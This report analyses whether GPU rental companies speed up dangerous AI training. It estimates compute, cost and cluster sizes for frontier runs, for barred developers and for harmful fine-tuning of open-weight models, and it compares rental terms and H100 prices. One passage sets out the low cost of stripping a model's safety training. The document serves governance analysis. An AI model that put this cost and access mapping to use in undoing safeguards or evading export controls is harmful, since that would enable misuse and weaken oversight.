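# Do hourly GPU rental companies speed up dangerous AI training? How to judge a provider and vet its customers

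## How AI chips are rented, and what counts as speeding up dangerous training

GPU rental companies let customers use AI chips over a network for a fee, so a developer can train a model without buying chips, building a data centre or finding the electricity to run it. *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025), a rating of providers by the research firm SemiAnalysis, tracked 209 of them. Most of what their customers do is harmless, but the same chips could train a model that helps someone build a biological weapon, or one that its own developer cannot control. To judge a particular provider, we can ask whether dangerous training would happen later, or not at all, if that provider shut down.

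### Chips, operations and clusters

A GPU (graphics processing unit) is a chip that does many calculations at once. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images, and AI researchers adopted them in the early 2010s because training a neural network mostly requires enormous amounts of simple arithmetic. People in the industry now use the word loosely for any chip made to train or run AI models. The H100, which Nvidia first shipped in 2022, is a convenient unit for comparing amounts of hardware.

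One arithmetic operation on decimal numbers is a FLOP, and the size of a training run is its total FLOP. An H100 can do at most about 989 trillion of them per second in the 16-bit number format common in training. (Patel, Chen and Nishball (2025), in *The GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System*, describe a provider's dashboard that uses this ceiling to estimate how fast a customer's job is running.) Real runs fall well short of the ceiling, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. If a run achieves 40% of peak speed, which is its utilisation, then one GPU-hour, meaning one chip for one hour, yields:

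989 × 10¹² × 0.40 × 3,600 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

A US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required developers to notify the government of training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. A run of that size would take about 70 million GPU-hours on H100s, or 8,000 years on one chip and about three months on 32,000.

Training takes many chips at once because of memory as well as time. The usual methods need about 16 bytes of memory per parameter (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), because they store running statistics alongside the model itself. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs about 1.1 terabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so training would fill 14 of them before any training data was loaded.

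Chips that work together on one job form a cluster. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses the word for any amount of computing power that can be viewed as a single system, even if its parts sit far apart. In practice, operators pack the parts close together because the chips must repeatedly exchange results. Each chip works through its own portion of the training data and calculates how the model's parameters should change. Before the next step, all the chips must combine their results so that every copy of the model stays the same. This repeats throughout the run, and the chips sit idle whenever the network between them is slow. Patel and colleagues estimate that halving the speed of this exchange reduces training speed by about 10% for a model of roughly 70 billion parameters. The reduction is 15 to 20% for a "mixture-of-experts"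 model, which sends different inputs to different parts of the model.

Clusters are also fragile. Most training software expects a fixed number of GPUs, so losing one server can halt the job on all the others. Even a network card that drops out for a microsecond can hang the run, and restarting can take up to half an hour. A thousand GPUs scattered across a thousand owners are therefore much worse for training a large model than a thousand in one building.

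### Who rents out GPUs

The largest providers are the general clouds, or "hyperscalers", such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rent out all kinds of computing, including AI chips. Neoclouds do little except rent out GPUs. Computer Weekly's *Neoclouds* quotes an analyst at the research firm Omdia, who recalls that they began by buying or leasing chips from Nvidia and reselling them in smaller bundles, and have since added software. CoreWeave is the best known of them. According to its *2025 Annual Report*, CoreWeave ran 43 data centres at the end of that year, and nine of the ten leading model providers used its cloud.

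A marketplace such as Vast.ai matches people who have GPUs with people who want them, and may own no chips itself. Vast.ai's explainer, *What Is a Neocloud?*, classes the company as an "asset-light" neocloud, while Analysys Mason's *Neocloud GPU-as-a-service (GPUaaS) providers* lists it as technically a marketplace. The second label is more useful here. A neocloud that owns its servers decides who can use them and can cut off access. On a marketplace, that control is split between the platform and many hardware owners, and the machines may be connected only by the public internet.

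Customers often use more than one kind of provider. PYMNTS's *AI Demand Is Fueling the Rise of Neoclouds* describes start-ups and research institutions that run their finished products on a large general-purpose cloud and use a neocloud for temporary training runs.

### By the hour, by the month, by the year

On-demand rental is the most flexible arrangement, because the customer pays only for the time used and can leave at any time. Vast.ai rents on these terms. On-demand rental suits development work and small jobs, but it typically costs the most per hour. "Spot" rental is cheaper, but the provider can take the machine back at short notice. Patel and colleagues say nobody trains on spot machines, because losing one server in the middle of a run disrupts all the others.

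A customer can reserve a cluster for weeks or months. AWS sells these reservations as Capacity Blocks. According to AWS (2026), a customer can book a block of one to 64 machines, with up to 512 GPUs in total, for as long as six months and up to eight weeks ahead. AWS's documentation, *Capacity Blocks for ML*, adds that AWS automatically places the machines in a block close together on a fast internal network, so the customer gets a working cluster.

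Leases run for years, and they make up most of CoreWeave's business. Its leases are "take-or-pay" contracts, averaging about five years, in which the customer pays for the agreed capacity whether or not it uses it. PYMNTS reports one agreement, worth $22.4 billion, under which CoreWeave supplies OpenAI with dedicated clusters. CoreWeave also offers pay-as-you-go access, but Patel and colleagues found in early 2025 that it rarely accepted short rentals.

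Frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable models of their time, generally don't rent chips by the hour as hobbyists do. The same provider can rent chips by the hour to one customer and supply another under something like a long-term lease, and its effect on dangerous training may come almost entirely from one of those two businesses.

### Why computing power is a place to intervene

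Training a model takes data, algorithms, computing power and skilled people. Sastry and colleagues base the general case for governing computing power on four properties. Large clusters are detectable because they fill buildings and draw as much electricity as a town. A cluster of 20,000 H100s uses more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. Chips are excludable because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, whereas nobody can recall a published algorithm or a downloaded model. Computing power is quantifiable, unlike talent. And very few firms make the most advanced chips, so there are few companies to monitor.

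Excludability is the property of AI chips that matters most for a rental company. Anyone who wants to use the chips must either possess them or rent them from someone who does, so rental providers control one of the only two means of access. A provider can refuse a customer at the start or disconnect one later.

The same paper acknowledges several limits. Training compute is only a rough proxy for what a model can do, and monitoring customers threatens their privacy and trade secrets. Most AI computing goes into running finished models, not training new ones, so the size of a provider's fleet alone is a poor guide to how much training happens there. The paper also concedes that some specialised models could be dangerous with very little compute, and it recommends excluding small-scale computing from such controls. This concession is especially relevant to hourly rental, where small jobs are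 typical.

### Three classes of dangerous training

"Dangerous training" covers at least three different activities, and a provider might matter a great deal to one and not at all to another.

In **frontier training**, a leading developer trains a system more capable than any before it. The worry is that the system could have abilities nobody has seen yet, including the ability to evade human control. These training runs need the largest clusters in existence, and only a handful of companies attempt them.

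**A capable model behind the frontier, from a developer that cannot buy the chips or that avoids safeguards.** US export rules already restrict sales of advanced chips to companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, Macau and a list of other countries. These companies could still rent chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department had earlier advised that the rules didn't cover selling computing capacity as a service, since the provider ships nothing to the user. The department moved to restrict this practice, called remote access, in November 2026. A company in an unrestricted country also belongs in this class if it trains a strong model and either skips the tests for dangerous abilities or leaves the finished model easy to steal.

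**Further training of an open-weight model for harmful use.** Anyone can download an open-weight model and continue training it. They might train it to stop refusing harmful requests, or train it on specialised material about pathogens or breaking into computers. Sastry and colleagues note that this further training typically needs much less compute than the original training, because someone else has already done the most compute-intensive part. The 2023 executive order similarly set a lower reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, at 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the general threshold.

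### What people disagree about

Some people consider the pace of frontier AI progress itself dangerous, whoever is responsible for it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, took roughly this position in its March 2023 open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. On this view, a provider that helps a careful, law-abiding developer finish its next model sooner does harm, because it leaves less time for safety research and for governments to react.

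Others think the danger depends on who trains and with what safeguards. American export policy works this way in practice. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the new control depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered. It does not stop an American frontier developer from renting as much as it can afford. Someone who holds this view might even welcome faster progress by a careful developer if it keeps a careless one from taking the lead.

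Some critics distrust licensing large amounts of compute more than they distrust the technology. Sastry and colleagues cite Adam Thierer and Jeremy Howard for the objection that such licensing could shut out competitors and concentrate power in a few firms. The paper also discusses other measures, including deliberately changing the overall pace of progress, and Sastry's co-authors differ a good deal over which measures they would support.

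Much of the disagreement is about whether adequate safeguards exist. If testing and security measures can contain the risk from a frontier model, who applies them matters a great deal and speed matters less. But the developer's identity offers little protection if nobody yet knows how to control a sufficiently capable system. Two people can therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same provider, because one counts a GPU-hour rented to a frontier developer as a harm and the other counts it as a benefit. The practical approach is to work out the effect on each class separately and let readers apply their own weights.

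### When acceleration is material

The effect that matters is the difference between what happens with the provider in the market and what would have happened without it. The number of GPU-hours the provider sold to a worrying customer is a poor measure of this, because the customer might have bought the same hours from another provider.

Suppose a developer needs 10²⁴ FLOP for a training run, which takes about 700,000 GPU-hours on H100s. If the developer rents 1,000 H100s from a provider, the run takes about 29 days. What did the provider contribute?

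- If a competitor would have supplied the same 1,000 chips two weeks later, the provider brought the model forward by two weeks and added no FLOP in the long run.
- If the developer could have found only 500 chips elsewhere, the run would have taken 58 days. The gain is about a month.
- If everyone else would have turned the developer away, the provider added the whole 10²⁴ FLOP and made one more actor able to train.

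The three measures are added FLOP, months gained, and the number of actors newly able to train. The most useful measure depends on the class of training. Frontier developers can already train, so what matters for them is how much compute they gain and how much sooner they finish. For a barred developer, or someone who wants to misuse an open-weight model, it may matter most whether they could have done the training at all without renting chips.

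For the frontier there is a crude way to turn FLOP into time. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute behind notable models doubled about every six months between 2010 and 2023. If a developer is moving along that trend, then:

months gained ≈ 6 × log₂(compute with the provider ÷ compute without it)

A provider that makes the developer's largest run 10% bigger moves the developer forward by about 0.8 months, and one that adds 1% does so by two or three days. I would use this formula only for a sense of scale, since the trend may have changed and better algorithms also drive progress.

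There is no formula for how large a gain must be to count as material. A gain of a few days at the frontier is hard to call material, but a gain of several months there almost certainly is, and so is enabling even one barred developer to train a capable model.

To judge a provider, one can take five questions in order:

1. How much computing power does each class of dangerous training need?
2. How much can a customer actually rent, in one cluster and for long enough?
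3. Do the provider's orders cause manufacturers to make more chips, or do they take chips from other buyers?
4. Which developers gain access that they could not get elsewhere?
5. How much of the remaining effect would disappear if the provider checked who its customers are and what they are doing?

This order saves work. For instance, a provider whose largest cluster is far too small for a frontier run cannot host one, so it could speed up the frontier only through its effect on chip production.

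## Estimating the GPU-hours and money a dangerous training run needs

The amount of arithmetic in a training run depends mainly on the size of the model and the amount of text it processes:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the chips perform two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. They then perform about four more per parameter to work backwards through the model and calculate how much each parameter contributed to the error. For a mixture-of-experts model, the formula counts only the "active" parameters, which are those used to process a given token. Training a model with 70 billion parameters, all of them active, on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

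A second formula gives what a group of chips can deliver:

FLOP delivered = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

If we round the H100's peak speed up to 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, one GPU-hour at 40% utilisation yields 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

Dividing a run's total FLOP by this number gives its GPU-hours. The table does this for three sizes, at an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour. (Real prices depend on the provider, the chip and the length of the commitment.)

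| Size of run | H100 GPU-hours | Cost at $3 per GPU-hour | Time on one cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 6.9 million | $21 million | 29 days on 10,000 chips |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 69 million | $208 million | 90 days on 32,000 chips |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 347 million | about $1 billion | 145 days on 100,000 chips |

The size of the cluster matters as much as the total GPU-hours. On 100 chips, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take almost eight years, and the model would be obsolete long before it was finished.

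### At the frontier

The largest training run known to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing power behind AI, produced Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. The run took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that it used 246 million H100-hours and cost about $490 million, at rental prices of roughly $1.90 to $2.20 per hour. Epoch AI got the same total when it spread the purchase price of the chips over their useful life and added the cost of electricity.

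The table's cost for a run of this size is more than twice as high. A little over half of the gap comes from the price per hour, and the rest comes from utilisation. To get 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP out of 246 million GPU-hours, xAI would have had to run its chips at about 57% of peak speed throughout, which would be unusually high. xAI may have done some of the arithmetic in a faster, less precise number format, or either the FLOP or the GPU-hour estimate may be off. Epoch AI warns that both estimates rest on vague public statements by xAI. The discrepancy hardly matters for judging a rental company, because either cost figure implies hundreds of millions of GPU-hours.

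There is no public estimate for the leading closed models of 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) introduces estimates of five frontier developers' computing capacity, but total capacity doesn't reveal the size of any single run. The best available substitute is the trend in training compute for frontier language models, which Epoch AI finds has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued after Grok 4, the largest runs of mid-2026 took something like 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 1.7 billion GPU-hours, and cost about $5 billion. This is a guess, since nobody outside the companies can see these runs. The Anthropic–Amazon data centre at New Carlisle, which Epoch AI equates to roughly 700,000 H100s, would need more than three months for a run of that size.

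The middle row of the table shows how quickly frontier-scale training runs become common. Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated had used more than 10²⁶ FLOP in training. Its researchers project around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030.

### A few months behind the frontier

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives an unusually full account of the Chinese developer DeepSeek's costs. The figures are dated, but they show what a strong model cost a developer that could not freely buy the best chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with the same peak speed but slower connections between chips. The run took 2.788 million GPU-hours, or $5.576 million at DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. Nearly all of it went into pre-training, the long first stage in which the model learns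 to predict text, which took less than two months.

The arithmetic supports these numbers, although *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) mentions that some people doubted them. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per GPU-hour, pre-training should have taken 2.3 million GPU-hours, and DeepSeek reports 2.66 million. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses different scaling formulas and predicts about 2.5 million GPU-hours for the whole run. DeepSeek's claim about the run itself is believable, but the company could have spent much more on research beforehand.

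DeepSeek's 2026 counterpart is about three times as large. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the Pro version has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. That implies about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost exactly the amount in the first row of the table, so the run would take about 6.7 million GPU-hours and cost $20 million at $3 per hour. DeepSeek judges that V4-Pro trails the leading models by roughly three to six months on reasoning tests. If that is right, about $20 million of computing time pays for the final training run of a model not far behind the frontier, with perhaps a fiftieth of the FLOP used for Grok 4.

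A small company can do a run of this general kind on somebody else's hardware. The American start-up Arcee, a team of 30 according to VentureBeat, trained its Trinity Large model, which has 13 billion active parameters, on 17 trillion tokens. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a cluster of 2,048 B300s, a newer Nvidia chip, run for Arcee by the infrastructure company Prime Intellect. VentureBeat reports that pre-training took 33 days.

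VentureBeat also reports that this single run cost $20 million, which is probably a mistake. If the cluster ran for all 33 days, it supplied about 1.6 million GPU-hours, so the price would have been more than $12 per GPU-hour. According to Arcee's own account in the newsletter Interconnects, the $20 million covered computing, salaries, data, storage and operations for four models over six months.

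### Further training of a model that already exists

The cost of training an open-weight model further depends on what the developer wants to change.

Changing how a model behaves is cheap. DeepSeek's entire post-training of V3, which turned a raw text predictor into an assistant, took only 5,000 GPU-hours, or $10,000. Post-training the much smaller *EngGPT2* (2026) took about 4,000 GPU-hours. Removing a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests costs even less. In 2023, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish reported that they had undone the safety training of Llama 2 models with up to 70 billion parameters for less than $200. This is plausible because, by the formula, training a model of that size on 100 million tokens takes about 29 GPU-hours, or less than $90.

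Teaching a model a new body of material takes more GPU-hours. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists the training costs of a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama adapted to South-East Asian languages. Its developers trained it on another 200 billion tokens and then on millions of example conversations. This took about 76,000 GPU-hours on clusters of 64 and 128 chips, or roughly $230,000 at $3 per hour. The paper also lists the cost of improving a model's reasoning. MiniMax, a Chinese company, spent three weeks, about 258,000 GPU-hours and $530,000 on this stage for its M1 model. It used 512 chips, as many as AWS offers in its largest short-term reservation.

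Models trained on biological data vary widely in size. Evo 2, a DNA sequence model that the Arc Institute released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion DNA letters. By the formula, its training needed 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which takes 1.6 million GPU-hours and costs just under $5 million. A run at the 2023 executive order's threshold for biological models, 10²³ FLOP, costs about $210,000.

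Removing a model's refusals takes so little computing that many people could do it on a machine they already own, so rental companies make little difference to it. It also gives access only to what the model can already do. Rental companies can make more of a difference to specialised training that uses tens or hundreds of chips for several weeks, because few individuals own such a cluster and many providers rent one out.

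### Where the estimates go wrong

A utilisation of 40% is a convenient assumption, and many real runs fall below it. Dividing each run's FLOP by its GPU-hours gives a check:

| Run | Chip | FLOP per GPU-hour | Approximate utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | H100 | 2.0 × 10¹⁸ | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (pre-training) | H800 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 35% |
| Apertus-70B | H200 | 1.05 × 10¹⁸ | 29% |
| EngGPT2 | A100 | 2.3 × 10¹⁷ | 20% |
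| Trinity Large | B300 | 8.2 × 10¹⁷ | 11% |

(Apertus is an open model from Swiss universities, with costs in the list from *Buy versus Build an LLM*. The A100 is the chip that preceded the H100. The figure for Trinity Large treats a B300 as twice as fast as an H100, which is VentureBeat's comparison, and includes any days on which the cluster stood idle.)

A run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs $15 million at 57% utilisation and $42 million at 20%. Utilisation depends partly on the model's design. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) compares small models that differ only in their number of "experts", the parts among which a model divides its inputs. Average utilisation fell from 35.7% with one expert to 22.0% with 32, and the models with 32 typically needed 1.69 times as many GPU-hours. Trinity Large has 256 experts in each of its divided layers. A run with a low FLOP count can therefore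 still be expensive.

Chips do arithmetic faster with less precise numbers, so a developer who trains in an 8-bit format may need fewer GPU-hours than you would estimate from the chip's 16-bit peak speed. DeepSeek did much of V3's training in an 8-bit format.

The usual estimates cover only the final training run, not the experiments and failed runs before it. DeepSeek says its $5.576 million figure leaves out earlier research and test runs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the estimated cost of the final runs behind released models with total spending on R&D computing at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The final runs made up 9.6% of the total at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. If the same shares applied to a $21 million run, the whole programme would cost between $92 million and $217 million.

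That multiplier is too high for some developers. A company that follows the leaders can read their papers, train on their models' output and skip experiments that others have already done. MiniMax's larger share fits this idea, but Z.ai's does not, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle it. On a smaller scale, the academic project behind *LinMix* (2026), a method for choosing training data, used about 34,000 GPU-hours for its published experiments and 51,000 in all, including preliminary work and failed jobs.

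The omitted work matters for judging providers because much of it runs on small clusters. A provider that could never host the final run might still supply the computing power for the months of experiments before it. MiniMax, for instance, rents all the computing power it uses for research and development.

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and training then favours the kinds of attempt that scored well. Most of the computing goes into producing the attempts, which chips do less efficiently than ordinary training. Denain and Wu assume 5 to 20% utilisation for reinforcement learning in their main text but 1 to 10% in their appendix, compared with 15 to 35% for ordinary training on H800s.

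At 10% utilization, a GPU-hour yields a quarter of the FLOP assumed in the standard conversion, so the same number of FLOP takes four times as many GPU-hours. MiniMax's reinforcement learning run kept 512 chips busy for three weeks and, by MiniMax's account, cost half a million dollars. At that utilization, it would come to roughly 9 × 10²² FLOP, less than 1% of a 10²⁵ FLOP run, so anyone looking only at FLOP would barely notice it.

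**Better algorithms** also keep reducing the computing needed to reach a given ability, so any estimate of what a dangerous model needs goes out of date. People disagree about how fast. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a range of five to 14 months. Halving every eight months is a reduction by a factor of 2.8 a year. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in January 2025 that the factor had reached about four a year.

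| Yearly reduction | FLOP for the same ability after one year | After two years | Cost after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 times | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | $2.6 million |
| 4 times | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 6.3 × 10²³ | $1.3 million |

(Both rows start from a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP, or $21 million, today.)

Comparing just two models can suggest much faster progress than either rate. DeepSeek-V3 used 2.8 million GPU-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1, released five months earlier, used 30.8 million, and *Rethinking LLM Advancement* rates Llama's performance as comparable or worse. But Meta chose a design in which every parameter is active, so the elevenfold difference partly reflects that choice rather than five months of progress across the field.

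A fairer comparison is between two of DeepSeek's own models. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), published only months after the V4-Pro report, reports that a new base model roughly matches V4-Pro's on knowledge, reasoning and coding. The new model has at most 16 billion active parameters and trained on 45 trillion tokens, so it needed about 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half as much as V4-Pro. DeepSeek ran the evaluations itself, and it credits better training data as well as the model's design.

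As the compute needed for a given ability falls, frontier developers use the savings to train more capable models, so their runs do not shrink. But a barred developer that wants a particular ability needs a smaller cluster each year, and a provider too small to help it now may be large enough in 2028.

### What money and chips do not supply

A developer with $20 million and 10,000 rented chips still needs people who can keep a run going. When Arcee trained Trinity Large, its early runs became unstable, some of its new GPUs failed intermittently, and its engineers had to try successive versions of their software to find one that ran well on the new chips. They kept spare machines ready and set an alarm to go off if no training step finished within three minutes. Arcee describes engineers waking up to find an expensive job in a bad state and having to decide whether to restart it or try to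 rescue it.

More experienced teams have the same trouble. While training V4, DeepSeek's engineers ran into repeated spikes in the model's error. Going back to an earlier saved copy helped only for a while. They eventually found two techniques that worked, though they admit they don't fully understand why. They published both, so other developers can now use them. The need for know-how slows newcomers down, but less each year that leading developers keep publishing what they learn.

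Data can be as hard to get as skill. Arcee hired a specialist company, DatologyAI, to select and prepare all of Trinity's pre-training data. DatologyAI used other models to write more than 8 trillion tokens of it, which itself took a good deal of computing. Some developers take a shortcut by training on a stronger model's answers. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had collected over 13 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anyone trying to build a model for biological misuse needs specialised data and enough expertise to tell whether the model's answers are correct, and a GPU rental company supplies neither.

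How much rented chips help therefore depends on which input is scarcest. For a would-be bioterrorist with an open-weight model, it is probably expertise. For Arcee it was money, since the $20 million was nearly half of all the funding the company had raised, according to VentureBeat. For DeepSeek it was chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that the problem had never been money but bans on shipments of advanced chips. A developer in that position already has the staff, data and know-how, so a provider willing to rent to it would supply the only missing input.

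## Finding out how much can be rented, on what terms and at what price

A developer who lacks only chips still has to find a provider with enough of them available, and the advertised hourly price doesn't show which providers have them. It helps to know the size of the largest cluster each provider rents, how long a customer can keep it, and how soon the customer can get it.

### Clusters for hire without a long contract

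The founders of the San Francisco Compute Company, or SF Compute, wanted to build an AI music generator. No provider would rent them a cluster at a price and on terms they could manage, so they started renting out large clusters for short periods. SF Compute's early advertisement *Bay Bridge* offered 1,024 H100s on a fast internal network for about $2.5 million a month. The company said every other provider required at least a one-year contract for a cluster that size, at about $25 million.

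The monthly rental works out at about $3.35 per GPU-hour, 20% more than the yearly rental at $2.80, but its total cost is only a tenth as much. At 40% utilisation, the cluster would perform about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a month, a third of what DeepSeek used to pre-train V3.

SF Compute now advertises rentals from one machine for an hour to thousands of machines for several years. Customers arrange larger deals with its staff and can resell time they no longer need. In mid-2026, according to SF Compute, customers also had to ask for InfiniBand, the fast network that large training runs use, because the company's virtual machines did not have it yet. Some clusters come from other providers, which the company vets, according to SF Compute's *Instance types*.

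Its competitors publish firmer limits. Together AI's *Together GPU Clusters* lists up to 256 GPUs by the hour, depending on availability, and more than 4,000 for up to six months if the customer pays in advance. Its maximums for particular chips are much smaller, such as 256 H100s and 1,000 H200s (a version of the H100 with more memory), so a customer would probably have to negotiate for 4,000 of one kind.

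Lambda rents clusters for between two weeks and a year. When it launched this service in July 2024, the largest cluster had 64 machines with eight GPUs each, or 512 GPUs in total. Lambda now advertises more than 2,000 GPUs, although it publishes H100 prices only for up to 256.

AWS has loosened its terms in the same way. Its *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML expands to P4d instances* (2024) gave a maximum of 14 days for short-term reservations, and the maximum is now six months. A customer can hold several blocks at once, but AWS caps the total at 256 machines per organisation on any date, or 2,048 GPUs at eight per machine.

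| Provider | Largest cluster | Longest term | List price per H100-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| SF Compute, early offer | 1,024 | One month in its example | About $3.35 |
| Together AI, hourly | 256 | Open-ended | $3.99 |
| Together AI, reserved | Over 4,000 (256 for H100s) | Six months | From $3.19 |
| Lambda | Over 2,000 | One year | $5.54 for 256 chips |
| AWS | 512 per block, 2,048 in all | Six months | $5.19 in the US |

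(Apart from SF Compute's, the prices date from August to October 2026.)

In theory, a customer could rent enough chips from AWS to train a strong model. A customer who rented AWS's maximum of 2,048 H100s for six months would get about 9 million GPU-hours, or 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, for $46 million. Training DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the same chips would take about four and a half months.

However, AWS's promise to keep machines close together applies only within a single block, so a customer who books four can't assume they will be near each other. A single run across all four might be slow or not work at all. Customers also pay when they book and can't cancel, so a developer who runs into trouble in the first week has already spent the money.

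The limits hardly restrict further training of an open-weight model. MiniMax used 512 chips to improve its M1 model's reasoning, and the developers who adapted Llama to South-East Asian languages used at most 128. Every provider in the table except Together AI's hourly service advertises clusters large enough for either project.

### How these clusters compare with the frontier

None of the short-term offers above comes close to supporting a frontier training run. Grok 4's training took an estimated 246 million GPU-hours, and a customer renting AWS's maximum of 2,048 chips would need almost 14 years to get that many. The Anthropic–Amazon data centre at New Carlisle, at roughly 700,000 H100s, is about 340 times that size.

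The world has plenty of chips, but a few companies own most of them. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, equivalent to around 5 million H100s, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Most of Google's share is in TPUs, which it designed itself. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or chips they rented abroad.

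If 5 million H100s is a quarter of the total, the world had the equivalent of about 20 million. Dividing a provider's fleet by that total gives its approximate share of the world's stock, so a provider with 20,000 H100s has about 0.1%. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* converts other chips into H100s by their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, and those chips may do better or worse on real work. The ownership estimates also rely on company statements and analysts' figures.

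Epoch AI also counts chips by owner rather than user, so when OpenAI trains on Microsoft's chips, they count as Microsoft's. It separately estimates that five leading developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI) used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, roughly 30% of the total. Epoch AI concludes that most AI computing power probably doesn't go to the frontier developers.

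Much of the computing in the remaining 70% already has a use. Google and Meta, for instance, run large models to choose advertisements and recommend posts, and cloud companies have their own long-standing customers. A newcomer can rent only what the owners haven't kept for themselves or promised to someone else.

### H100 prices since 2023

AWS launched its H100 machines in July 2023 at about $98 an hour on demand, or over $12 per chip. Customers who committed for longer paid much less. SF Compute's comparison price of $2.80 for a yearly contract probably comes from the same period of shortage, which lasted into 2024.

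Prices then fell as chipmakers delivered more H100s and Nvidia prepared its next generation, Blackwell. By October 2025, a one-year H100 contract was down to $1.70 per GPU-hour, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Most observers expected the price to keep falling, since Blackwell chips do the same work more cheaply.

The rental price rose by almost 40% in five months, reaching $2.35 in March 2026. SemiAnalysis attributes this mainly to demand for running finished models, especially AI agents that write software. A shortage of memory chips also made new servers more expensive, and some providers postponed or cancelled their plans to install them. Some customers renewed their H100 contracts at the same rate they had agreed two or three years earlier, even though the hardware was widely expected to lose value quickly.

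Short-term prices then rose too. When Together AI launched its self-service clusters in September 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025), its *GPU Clusters* listed H100s at $2.99 an hour. It now charges $3.99. AWS raised its prices for reserved blocks in January 2026 (InfoQ, 2026), and again by about 20% in July, according to Converge Digest. The January rise came only months after AWS had cut some of its other GPU prices by up to 45%, according to ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices*.

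The neocloud Nebius raised its on-demand price for an H100 from $3.85 to $4.50 an hour on 1 October 2026. Asianet Newsable reports that the price of an H200 rose from $4.50 to $5.40, a B200 (a Blackwell chip) from $7.15 to $8.50, and the newer B300 from $7.85 to $9.50. This was Nebius's second increase in three months, according to Gopal and Jayaprakash. Customers who reserve large clusters for several months can get a discount.

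| H100 price | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year contract (SemiAnalysis) | $1.70 in October 2025 | $2.35 in March 2026 | +38% |
| AWS reserved block, US | $3.93 in March 2025 | $5.19 in August 2026 | +32% |
| Together AI, hourly | $2.99 in September 2025 | $3.99 in October 2026 | +33% |
| Nebius, on demand | $3.85 in September 2026 | $4.50 in October 2026 | +17% |

(The AWS prices come from AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*, which keeps the older rate in a worked example.)

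An index from the data company Ornn fits this pattern. Asianet Newsable reports that the index showed H100 prices rising 35% between January and October 2026. Prices for newer chips rose far more, by 120% for the B200 and 160% for the H200.

The sellers' prices and the index show fairly similar rises in H100 prices, though they differ on the price itself. Renting the chips for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would have cost about $12 million at the one-year rate of October 2025, and would cost $31 million at Nebius's on-demand price a year later.

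### Why price indexes disagree

In mid-October 2026, one index put an H100 at $2.74 per GPU-hour, while a survey of advertised prices put it at $3.53. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) explains that the index used completed rentals from neoclouds and gave larger rentals more weight. The survey figure was the median of 36 rates from 34 providers. Large customers negotiate discounts, so giving their rentals more weight usually lowers the index.

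Advertised prices are also slow to change. According to SemiAnalysis, providers set an on-demand price and leave it alone until their chips are either idle or sold out. These prices therefore stay flat for months and then jump. Between changes, the best sign of demand is occupancy, which providers rarely publish.

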